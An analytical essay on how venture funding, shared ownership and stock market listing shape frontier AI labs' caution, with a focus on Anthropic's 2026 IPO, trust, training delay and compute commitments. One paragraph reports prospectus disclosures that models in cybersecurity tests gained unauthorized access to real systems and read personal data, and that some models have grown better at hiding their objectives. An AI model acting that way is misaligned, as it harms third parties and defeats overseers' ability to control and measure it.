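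Investors' power over the trust is less clear. Lawyers who helped design it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) that a supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement, and that the required share would grow over time as AI became more powerful. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust. But loops found no such power in the company's charter as it stood in October, and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

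The trustees choose their successors and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. The current four are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. As in Weiss's point about competence, such trustees may be very hard to bully and still rely on the founders to tell them which models are dangerous.

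Amazon, Google and the chip makers keep some influence through their contracts. AMD, for example, agreed to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and deployed its chips. It paid half at the IPO, and the other half still depends on milestones, so deploying fewer chips would delay the payment. Suppliers also have rights if Anthropic falls behind on its rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to press for anything.

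### Angels who invested for safety

Some investors have instead wanted to make the labs more cautious. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, became worried about AI after reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about its dangers since the early 2000s. Tallinn invested in DeepMind soon after its founding and joined its board. By his own account, he wanted to argue for caution inside the company and to take the place of investors with no interest in safety.

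That influence ended when Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders had reportedly made the sale conditional on an ethics board and a ban on military uses. Google never disclosed who sat on the board. DeepMind then spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and in 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had refused. This is the clearest case of an owner refusing safeguards that a lab had asked for. Google owned all the shares, so it could refuse without pressure or bargaining.

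Tallinn tried again in 2021 by leading Anthropic's first round. Two years later he told the news site Semafor that he thought the strategy of investing in AI companies to make them safer had failed. He was glad that a lab focused on safety existed, but he also saw it as proliferation because it added one more company building the technology. He had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

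Elon Musk gave a similar reason for his DeepMind stake, saying in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on a possibly dangerous technology. He went on to help start two more AI labs, OpenAI and later xAI.

The racing models give some support to Tallinn's second thoughts. In Gan's calculation, adding a third lab to two racing ones raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 57%, even if the new lab restrains itself by following the ideal common rule.

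But the model leaves out the most hopeful possibility, that a careful lab changes what other labs do. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that called for stronger safety measures as its models became more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months. They might have done so anyway, since governments were asking for similar policies. If Anthropic's example led them to publish sooner, Tallinn may have judged the attempt too harshly.

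One donor's grant led to a vote on OpenAI's board, which no investor had. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, a tiny part of what the company has raised since. The foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the nonprofit's board. He left in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at the foundation, joined the same year. In 2023 she voted to dismiss Altman, but he returned after Microsoft and the staff backed him.

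### Investors with stakes in rival labs

Venture firms used to avoid backing direct competitors, because a founder won't share plans with an investor who also advises a rival. OpenAI tried to hold its backers to something like that. In 2024 it reportedly asked investors not to fund a list of competitors that included Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Two years later many of the largest investors had stakes on several sides:

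| Investor | Labs it has invested in |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence |
| Amazon | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Google | Anthropic, and it owns Google DeepMind |
| MGX | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI |
| Sequoia | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence |
| Andreessen Horowitz | OpenAI, xAI, Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence |

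In theory, shared ownership should slow the race. In the earlier example, Lab A and Lab B each gain 20 points if both are careful and lose 40 if both are fast. If only one is fast, it gains 22 and the other loses 42. An investor who owns a tenth of each lab gains 4 points when both are careful, loses 2 when one is fast and loses 8 when both are. Each lab does 2 points better by being fast, whatever the other does, but the investor does worse whenever either lab hurries.

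Giving a rival's result even a little weight could change a lab's choice. If Lab A's managers gave Lab B's result about a thirtieth as much weight as their own, they would choose to be careful whatever Lab B did. That figure depends on how much the labs fear a catastrophe. If each lab would lose 100 points in a catastrophe instead of 250, the managers would need to give Lab B's result more than a third as much weight as their own to make the same choice.

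Economists disagree about whether shared owners weaken competition in practice. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) found that American air fares were 3% to 7% higher because the same large funds owned shares in competing airlines, which suggests that the airlines competed less hard. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the industry and found no such effect.

Research on venture capital is closer to the case of the labs. Li, Liu and Taylor (2023) studied drug start-ups that shared a venture investor and found that when one pulled ahead, the investor tended to hold back funding and projects at the one that lagged. If investors did the same with AI labs, fewer labs would be in the race, but those remaining would not necessarily be more careful. This hasn't happened among the frontier labs so far, and the investors in the table have mostly kept funding several at once.

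Drug start-ups usually have a venture investor on the board who can stop a project, but investors who own shares in more than one frontier lab mostly can't do this. Their Anthropic shares carry no votes or are outvoted by the founders' share, and the nonprofit picks OpenAI's directors. The shared owner in the example would like both labs to slow down but can't make them.

The largest shared owners may not want labs to compete less. Nvidia earns money whenever a lab buys more of its chips, whichever lab wins, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computers to the labs. If two labs that Nvidia part-owns each spend an extra $10 billion to outdo each other, its shares in both may lose a little value, but it could take in much of the $20 billion as sales. Holding stakes in several rivals gives such an owner a reason to keep them all running.

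## Whether a stock market listing makes a lab more or less cautious

An IPO removes several incentives for risk-taking that come with venture funding. Preferred shares normally convert to common stock, so no shareholder has the right to be paid first. Index funds, unlike venture funds, earn no carried interest and have no ten-year deadline. If venture terms were the main cause of recklessness, a lab should become more careful once it lists. But a listing also gives the lab a share price that changes daily and shareholders who can sell at any time, and economists disagree about how these affect a company's judgment.

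### Private and public ownership compared

| | Private lab | Listed lab |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Investors see the accounts, and outsiders see very little | Everybody sees audited accounts, quarterly results and a description of the risks |
| Price | Changes when a new round closes, perhaps once a year | Changes throughout the trading day |
| Who loses if the lab fails | Wealthy individuals, funds, strategic investors, staff | The same groups, plus ordinary savers, many of them through index funds |
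| Takeover | A buyer has to negotiate with the main owners | A buyer can make an offer directly to the public, unless the founders control the vote |
| Lawsuits by shareholders | Rare, since there are few shareholders and they know the company | Common after a sharp fall in the price |
| Time horizon | Investors are mostly stuck until an exit | Owners can stay for decades or sell in seconds |

Outsiders bear the harm to the public in both columns. A listing slightly raises the amount victims could collect in court, because it brings the lab new cash. The takeover row hardly applies to Anthropic, where the founders' single share outvotes all the others in a vote on selling the company.

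Shareholder lawsuits are the most direct way that a listing could make a company careful. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety. A Delaware judge let the case go ahead in 2021, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The directors' insurers paid the full $237.5 million settlement, and Boeing agreed to add a director with relevant expertise. But the payment was only about 0.2% of Boeing's market value, and Boeing had already been listed for decades when it made its mistakes.

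### Why a share price might discourage care

Jeremy Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may sacrifice future profit to raise this year's, even when investors aren't fooled. Suppose a lab can skip $100 million of safety testing this year but will then have to spend $150 million on repairs next year. Investors can see its profit but not its testing, and they value the lab at 20 times its yearly profit, so skipping the testing adds $2 billion to its valuation this year.

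Investors know that labs are tempted to skip the tests, so they assume every lab has done so and subtract $100 million from its reported profit. A lab that did skip them is valued fairly. A lab that ran them has already reported $100 million less profit, so the same deduction leaves it valued $2 billion too low. Every lab therefore skips the tests, even though this wastes $50 million and deceives no one.

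The result depends on managers caring about today's share price and on investors being unable to see the testing. If labs published test results that investors could check, the honest lab wouldn't lose its $2 billion.

Daniel Ferreira, Gustavo Manso and André Silva (2014) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Incentives to Innovate and the Decision to Go Public or Private*. Insiders at a private company may be able to sell their shares before news of a failure gets out, which makes them more willing to try things that might fail. At a public company, the share price rises as soon as good news appears, so insiders do better with a conventional project whose success they can profit from quickly. The economists therefore expect companies to stay private while they explore new ideas and to list once they are exploiting proven ones. By that reasoning, private ownership would suit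 LeCun's AMI Labs, while a listing would suit a lab that sells ever larger versions of a working model.

The model covers risks to the owners' money, which are different from risks to the public. A manager who avoids uncertain research may still release a dangerous product, because releasing products is conventional. A new safety technique is also an experiment that might fail, so a listed lab could neglect it for the same reason it neglects other experiments.

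The case for a stock market listing is that disclosure and liability discourage recklessness. An executive who would have to report an accident to millions of shareholders, some of whom would sue, has more reason to prevent it than one who can settle the matter quietly with a few investors.

### What happened to firms that listed

Companies that go public differ from companies that don't, so a simple comparison can't isolate the effect of listing. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Shai Bernstein, 2015) compares American firms that filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003, about 1,500 that completed it and about 300 that withdrew and stayed private.

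A firm may withdraw its filing because it is in trouble, which would still bias the comparison. So Bernstein used how the Nasdaq index moved in the two months after each firm filed. A fall in the index makes firms more likely to withdraw, but it should have little to do with the quality of one firm's research several years later. Bernstein could then estimate the effect of listing from the part of the decision that was due to chance.

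Over the next five years, the listed firms produced about as many patents as they would have without listing, but other inventors cited those patents about 40% less. Inventors were 18% more likely to leave a firm that had listed, and the quality of the remaining inventors' work fell by nearly half. The listed firms also hired more new inventors and bought other companies for their patents.

This is strong evidence that listing changes research, but weaker evidence about why. Inventors may work less hard because they can sell their shares. But Bernstein found a smaller decline where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to dismiss, which suggests that shareholder pressure was part of the cause.

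In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist matched American public companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries and compared their investment. The private companies invested about 6.8% of their assets each year and the public ones about 3.7%. Private companies also adjusted their investment about three and a half times as strongly when their opportunities changed. The difference was concentrated in industries where share prices react most to profit announcements, as Stein's argument predicts.

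Other researchers have found the reverse. Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021) used tax returns in *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* and found that public companies invested more than comparable private ones, especially in research. In *Financial Dependence and Innovation*, Viral Acharya and Zhaoxia Xu (2017) found that public firms had more and better patents than private ones in industries that need a lot of outside money. Frontier AI needs more outside money than almost any other industry, so this result may be the most relevant to the labs.

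### Safety records at listed companies

Patents and investment are weak evidence about accidents. A few economists have studied accidents directly, and most of their results count against public ownership. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, found that workers at American companies that barely met analysts' profit forecasts suffered more injuries than workers at companies that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. The companies that barely met them had cut discretionary spending and given their workers more to do, which looks a lot like Stein's skipped test.

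In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021), Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw found that injury rates fell after private equity firms bought listed companies and took them private. Injury rates didn't change when the company was already private.

In *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms*, Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2020) found that independent private companies emitted less greenhouse gas than public ones and paid fewer penalties. Private companies with financial sponsors, such as private equity funds, polluted about as much as public ones. A lab with many institutional investors looks more like the sponsor-backed companies, so on this evidence an IPO wouldn't change its behaviour much.

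The best evidence that disclosure makes companies more careful comes from mining. A law passed in 2010 made listed American mine owners include their safety records in their financial reports, although a government website already published them. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared these mines with others in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*. Safety citations and injuries both fell by more than a tenth relative to the other mines. The extra care also slightly reduced output per worker.

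Together, these studies suggest that pressure to hit a profit target makes companies less safe and that an obligation to publish comparable safety figures makes them safer. A listed AI lab faces the profit pressure automatically, but it has to publish comparable safety figures only if regulators decide what it must count, and nobody has yet agreed on an AI equivalent of an injury rate.

### Founders whom shareholders can't dismiss

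Most firms in these samples were far smaller than a frontier lab, and their ordinary shareholders could usually replace the managers. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. Going by Bernstein's finding about chief executives who chair their boards, Anthropic should be less sensitive to its shareholders than a typical newly listed firm.

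Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so the company is a good guide to how much voting control protects a founder. In October 2022 Altimeter Capital, a Meta shareholder, publicly asked the company to cut its staff costs by a fifth and spend less on virtual reality. Days later, Meta reported disappointing results and its shares fell by about a quarter in one day. Within two weeks Zuckerberg announced 11,000 job cuts, but Meta kept spending more than $10 billion a year on virtual reality, which he cared about.

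A founder who can't be fired may still respond to the share price, because labs pay researchers partly in shares and rivals can hire them away more cheaply when the price falls. Such a founder could protect a safety programme, as Zuckerberg protected virtual reality, or could cut it at the first bad quarter if they didn't care much about it.

Google DeepMind has belonged to a listed company since 2014, longer than any other frontier lab. Alphabet covered its losses for years, which doesn't look like short-termism. In February 2023, though, an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. If investors were punishing carelessness, managers had a reason to slow down. But investors may also have feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which had just put OpenAI's technology into its search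 engine, and that would have given managers a reason to hurry.

### The listings of 2026

Two Chinese labs, Zhipu AI (which makes the GLM models) and MiniMax, went public before any American lab. Both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, raising roughly $600 million each, and released new flagship models the following month. Work on those models must have started before the listings, so the timing isn't evidence that the stock market hurried the labs, but the listings didn't delay the releases either.

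SpaceX followed in June at $135 a share, raising $75 billion, or nearly $86 billion after the underwriters (the banks that run a share sale) used their option to sell extra shares. The shares at one point fell below $135 but stood at $147.95 in late October (Primack, 2026, *Anthropic files for its IPO*). SpaceX's share price is a poor measure of what investors think of xAI's safety practices because the lab is only one part of the company.

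Anthropic was the first American company to list mainly as a frontier lab. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range* (Compton, 2026) reports that the target had been $70 to $78. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that the offering consisted of 980 million shares, which comes to $81.3 billion. About $79 billion of this was for the company, before fees, and $2 billion was for selling shareholders. It was the largest IPO on record, not counting SpaceX's extra shares. The underwriters also had 30 days to buy another 147 million shares, worth $12.2 billion at the IPO price.

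OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in May, a few weeks before Anthropic did, but put off its listing until 2027. So for some months, one of the two largest independent labs is public and the other is private. This loosely resembles Bernstein's comparison of firms that completed an IPO with firms that withdrew one, but there is only one firm in each group, and chance did not decide which lab listed first.

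### What Anthropic told buyers about risk

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Axios counted 69,800 words on risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

Anthropic warned that people inside and outside the company worry that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It told buyers that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a badly behaved model could undermine that work. Some models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may make their safety harder to measure. Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC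 filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing its own safeguards as "incomplete".

The prospectus also describes past incidents. During cybersecurity tests, four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. A private lab might also disclose such incidents, and Anthropic often has, but a listed company risks a lawsuit if it conceals information that matters to its share price.

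Long warnings don't prove that a company is candid, because they also help protect it from shareholders' claims that it misled them. But candour can hurt a company in other lawsuits, and Anthropic warned that people suing it might use its public statements about AI risk. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that a prospectus covers harms to the public only so far as they might cost the company money. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions their loss of skills. Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering AI's harms to everyone else. The mining study suggests that this would work best if it contained figures that outsiders could compare between labs.

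Buyers learned less about what Anthropic would spend or give up for safety. Axios had noted in June that some investors might value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends on having the best models and that their abilities may grow faster than its safety measures. But Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic presented slowing down as something for the whole industry to do together, and told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to build better AI.

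Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earned from its best models.

### The delay announced eleven days after the debut

Trading began on 19 November. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws to slow the development of AI and described steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for them. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long and costly first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic would use the time to make the model safer and harder to steal, and might extend the delay if progress was too slow. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical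 staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei attributed the delay to a wish for higher standards, not to any incident, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

If shareholders dislike caution, the price should have fallen. Instead it had its best close since the IPO:

| Date | Share price |
|---|---|
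| 18 November, IPO price | $83 |
| 19 November, first close | Just over $97 |
| Week of 23 November, lowest point | Below $83 |
| 27 November, close | About $92 |
| 30 November, opening | About $98 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 |

Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on 30 November, adding about $190 billion to its market value. This gives some support to the view that a listed lab can be careful without hurting its share price, but there are several other possible explanations. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), a Korean market report, credits the safety measures but also mentions bargain hunters buying after the shares fell below the IPO price. AI shares in general also rose that day, including Alphabet by 7.4%.

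Reuters also reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in a type of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and shares in cybersecurity companies jumped 8% to 12%. Investors may have taken the report as a sign of how capable Anthropic's models had become. Over half of the day's gain came after the market opened, when Amodei's announcement was already public. Traders usually react to such news within minutes, so something else probably caused much of the later rise.

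A six-week delay also costs too little to show up in a price this volatile. If it pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks, and investors discounted later profits by 10% a year, the company's value would fall by about 1.2%, or $14 billion. Anthropic's shares had moved by much more than that on ordinary days, including a fall of 8.5% on their second day. The delay would cost much more if customers left for a rival with a better model, but on 30 November investors had no particular reason to expect that.

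The six-week delay also does little to slow AI down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that it will set back dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each significantly better model to help build the next one. The forecasters expect this to matter more. If Anthropic kept it up while AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months.

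The listing probably didn't cause the delay. In September, two months before the IPO, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had already called for slower progress and blamed commercial incentives for worsening the risks. Criticism of the company was also growing. Several safety researchers had broken with it, and on the day trading began, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against using AI to build better AI.

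In September, Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers but not concerned enough to postpone the IPO. The order of events did favour Anthropic financially. Each dollar off the IPO price would have cost it about $956 million, so it had a reason to avoid unsettling buyers beforehand. That incentive is not evidence that Anthropic chose the date for this reason. Securities law also discourages such a plan, because buyers can sue a company that hides an important decision while selling them shares.

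Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, but adds that at other times it doesn't. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its safety work in January, it will have to either extend the delay or start the training run, and a longer delay would test its shareholders' patience more than the first six weeks.

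## How easily the funding could dry up

Shareholders who lose patience with a lab can rarely close it, but they can refuse to put in more money. Investors often stop funding companies at the same time, for reasons that have little to do with any one company. Frontier labs are more exposed to this financing risk than most start-ups because each new generation of models has cost far more than the last.

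### Three rounds or one

Suppose a lab needs three more rounds of funding before its sales can support it, and each round has an 80% chance of closing regardless of the lab's progress. The chance that all three close is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A lab that raised the same total in a single round would have an 80% chance of getting its money.

Part of the risk comes from what investors expect of one another. A fund that thinks other funds will hold back next year has reason to hold back now, since its money would be wasted if the next round failed. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare this to making a test less informative, because a good result is worth less to an investor if the next step might not get funded.

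Paying everything at the start removes this risk, but investors then can't stop after a bad result. In the next example, a lab needs $1 billion in each of three rounds, and the first billion shows whether its method works. The lab will be worth $20 billion if the method works and all three rounds close, and nothing otherwise. The first round already has its investors. The table gives the expected profit of everyone who funds the lab.

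| Chance that the method works | Paying in stages, later rounds certain | Paying in stages, each later round 80% likely | Paying all $3 billion at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.8 billion | $0.1 billion | –$1 billion |
| 50% | $8 billion | $4.7 billion | $7 billion |
| 90% | $15.2 billion | $9.2 billion | $15 billion |

One big round recovers nearly all the value that financing risk takes from a lab that will probably succeed. For a long shot, the big round loses money, because nine times out of ten the lab spends the second and third billions on a method that everyone knows has failed. Funding the long shot in stages barely breaks even. The two approaches are equally good when the method has about a 23% chance of working.

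So we would expect investors who fear a shortage to write very large cheques to labs they already trust and stop funding unproven ones. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also predict that the most novel start-ups suffer most when funding is unreliable. The giant rounds of 2026 fit this prediction, since they went to two labs whose products were already selling, but the $1 billion that Safe Superintelligence raised without a product fits it poorly.

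The example's assumption that an unfunded lab is worth nothing is harsh. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out that competition among large companies to buy start-ups reduces financing risk, because a promising company can sell itself at a decent price when it can't find investors. Microsoft's payment to Inflection AI worked roughly like that.

### Earlier booms and slumps

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that start-ups funded in booms failed more often but did better when they succeeded. Inventions often start booms, so the inventions, rather than the money, might explain this. The two economists therefore looked at money that reached venture funds for unrelated reasons. Pension funds tend to set one budget for all private investments, so venture funds get more when buyout funds, which buy established companies, are also raising a lot. This extra money still led to more novel start-ups. The same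 investors, including the most experienced, changed what they backed, so the pattern doesn't come only from careless newcomers.

Sabrina Howell, Josh Lerner, Ramana Nanda and Richard Townsend found in *Financial Distancing* (2020) that early-stage venture investment fell by 38% in the two months after the coronavirus pandemic reached the United States, while late-stage investment hardly changed. Early-stage investment had also been more sensitive than late-stage investment to recessions between 1976 and 2017. Patents that venture-backed companies applied for during recessions attracted fewer citations, were less original and had weaker links to basic science. The effect was larger for companies whose backers specialised in early stages.

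This suggests that a general recession would hurt young labs more than OpenAI or Anthropic. But two months is a short test, and late-stage funding has dried up before. American venture investment of all kinds fell from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003, after the dot-com bubble burst.

In the most recent slump, American venture investment fell by about half between 2021 and 2023, but funding for AI held up. In January 2023 Microsoft promised OpenAI its largest investment up to then, and Amazon and Google promised Anthropic billions later that year. Investors had lost confidence in other software companies and were moving towards AI. This is little reassurance if the next slump starts in AI, for which the dot-com crash is the closer parallel.

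### FTX's stake in Anthropic

In the spring of 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its sister trading firm supplied $500 million of the $580 million that Anthropic raised. The $500 million was about 71% of all the money Anthropic had raised since its founding. When FTX went bankrupt that November, Anthropic had no product on sale and lost the backer it would naturally have turned to for its next round.

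Anthropic survived FTX's collapse mainly because FTX had already paid the $500 million it invested. An investor who owns shares can sell them but can't take the money back out of the company. Anthropic still had cash when it found new investors, and Google put in about $300 million within a few months. If FTX had promised the $500 million in yearly instalments, Anthropic would have lost the unpaid ones.

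FTX's bankruptcy managers had to sell the stake in 2024. They sold about two-thirds of it in March for $884 million and the rest by June for about $450 million. The total was more than two and a half times what FTX had paid, and it helped to repay FTX's customers. The stake, nearly 8% of Anthropic, would have been worth about $118 billion at the IPO price before dilution. The sale did Anthropic no visible harm, since other investors were eager to buy.

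FTX's collapse hurt some safety researchers more than it hurt the lab. The company's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had committed about $160 million by September 2022, much of it to work on reducing catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Its staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and warned that many of the promised grants would go unpaid. The bankruptcy managers later pursued some of the money already paid out, including $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

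Anthropic was also lucky with the timing. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, and investors rushed to find an alternative to OpenAI. The case shows that a lab can survive the loss of its main backer if it has cash in hand and somebody else wants to invest. It is weaker evidence that a lab could survive that loss while investors were leaving AI altogether.

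### What Anthropic has promised to pay

A lab that can cut its spending quickly has little to fear from a shortage of money. Anthropic can't do this, because it has signed contracts for computing power many years ahead. Press reports of how much it owes under these contracts range from $417 billion to $900 billion, mostly because the reports count different things.

| Reported total | What it counts |
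|---|---|
| $417 billion | Leases for computing and infrastructure |
| $542–567 billion | Those leases, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for Google's chips in 2028–2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases of at least $475 billion, plus leases of chips |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz's total from the October prospectus |
| $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases in the version of 2 November |
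| $900.9 billion | Purchases and leases in the version of 10 November |

*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) describes the $417 billion as future leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds the estimate for Google's chips to that figure, but dates the $417 billion to the last day of 2025. That date can't be right, because Anthropic had only about $50 billion of signed leases waiting to start and $55 billion of minimum purchases at the end of 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

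By the end of June 2026, leases that hadn't yet started had grown to $321.4 billion and minimum purchases to $265.6 billion. Agreements made or changed after June added about $245 billion. Together these come to $832 billion, close to Mowshowitz's $800 billion, though Global Data Center Hub warns that the prospectus's measures overlap and can't simply be added. The $417 billion is probably the leases signed by June plus some signed later. It leaves out most of what Anthropic owes cloud companies for computing power it buys rather than leases.

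The payments stretch over nearly twenty years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the dates, and the yearly averages follow if the sum for 2030 includes the first year's payments:

| Period | Due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
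| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

These promises also vary in how firm they are. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) counts at least $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. The payments fall due only as the three companies deliver that capacity, so a data centre that opens late delays the bill. Some of the power contracts run for 20 years, while the chips they will supply are on five-year leases.

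Anthropic has a looser contract with SpaceX, which rents it computers built for SpaceX's own lab, xAI. SpaceX's filing, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, set the price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion in all. But either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to less than $4 billion at any time, and it can lose the computers in three months if SpaceX, its competitor, wants them back. Anthropic made further deals with SpaceX by October, which Forlini puts at up to $120.5 billion in total.

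Anthropic has committed to spend much more on computing than its customers have committed to spend with it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many of them can leave with little or no notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract, roughly a fifth of its average annual computing commitment. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year, non-cancellable contracts.

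At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic has to order computing power years before it knows how much it will sell. If it orders too little, customers go elsewhere, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. He said the company plans for sales near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to exceed nine times out of ten. How cautious that plan is depends on the accuracy of forecasts for a business whose sales grew more than tenfold in a year, and Anthropic admits to having underestimated its needs before.

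### How long the cash would last

Anthropic's sales are its strongest protection. They reached $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11,555 million in the second and $1,382 million a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It attributed the loss mainly to renting $5 billion of computing power at short notice, which costs much more than ordering years ahead, and to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

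The first-half net loss of $80.7 billion, on sales of $16.3 billion, came almost entirely from a rise in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. The operating loss was only $693 million.

If Saltmarsh borrowed $1 billion on a note that the lender could swap for 10 million shares, the note would be worth $1 billion while the shares traded at $100. If the shares rose to $500, the note would be worth $5 billion, and Saltmarsh would have to report the extra $4 billion as a loss, though no money would leave the company. It would report its biggest losses when investors were most enthusiastic about it. The other shareholders would bear the real cost, because they would own a smaller part of the company once the lender swapped the note for shares. Mowshowitz treats Anthropic's notes as already converted in practice, so losses on this scale shouldn't recur.

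Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half and had $131 billion on hand. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its IPO had closed and that the banks had bought all the extra shares on offer. Based on the number of shares sold, the company raised about $91.5 billion before fees. The private sale to Google and the chip companies brought in another $26 billion, so its cash is probably close to $250 billion.

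Suppose Anthropic raised no more money and its sales stayed at the third quarter's pace, about $68 billion a year. By the end of 2030 it would have sold about $288 billion and owed $452 billion for computing, leaving a gap of about $163 billion. Its other costs were about $8 billion in the first half of 2026, and at that rate they would add almost $70 billion. The total shortfall would be about $232 billion, so Anthropic's cash would just about last until 2031. If sales instead fell by a third and stayed there, the cash would run out early in 2030.

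This estimate is rough because it spreads the computing bills evenly, when they probably rise over time, and counts some costs, such as shares paid to employees, that use no cash. But it does show that a closed funding market alone wouldn't sink Anthropic for several years. The danger is that investors' money becomes scarce while sales fall, and a slump in AI could easily cause both.

In *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, Ortutay (2026) is gloomier and thinks Anthropic will probably run through its cash quickly without new money. That is right if the company keeps signing contracts as it did in 2026, when its commitments grew more than eightfold in under a year. The $6.2 billion of debt that Ortutay mentions is small beside everything else.

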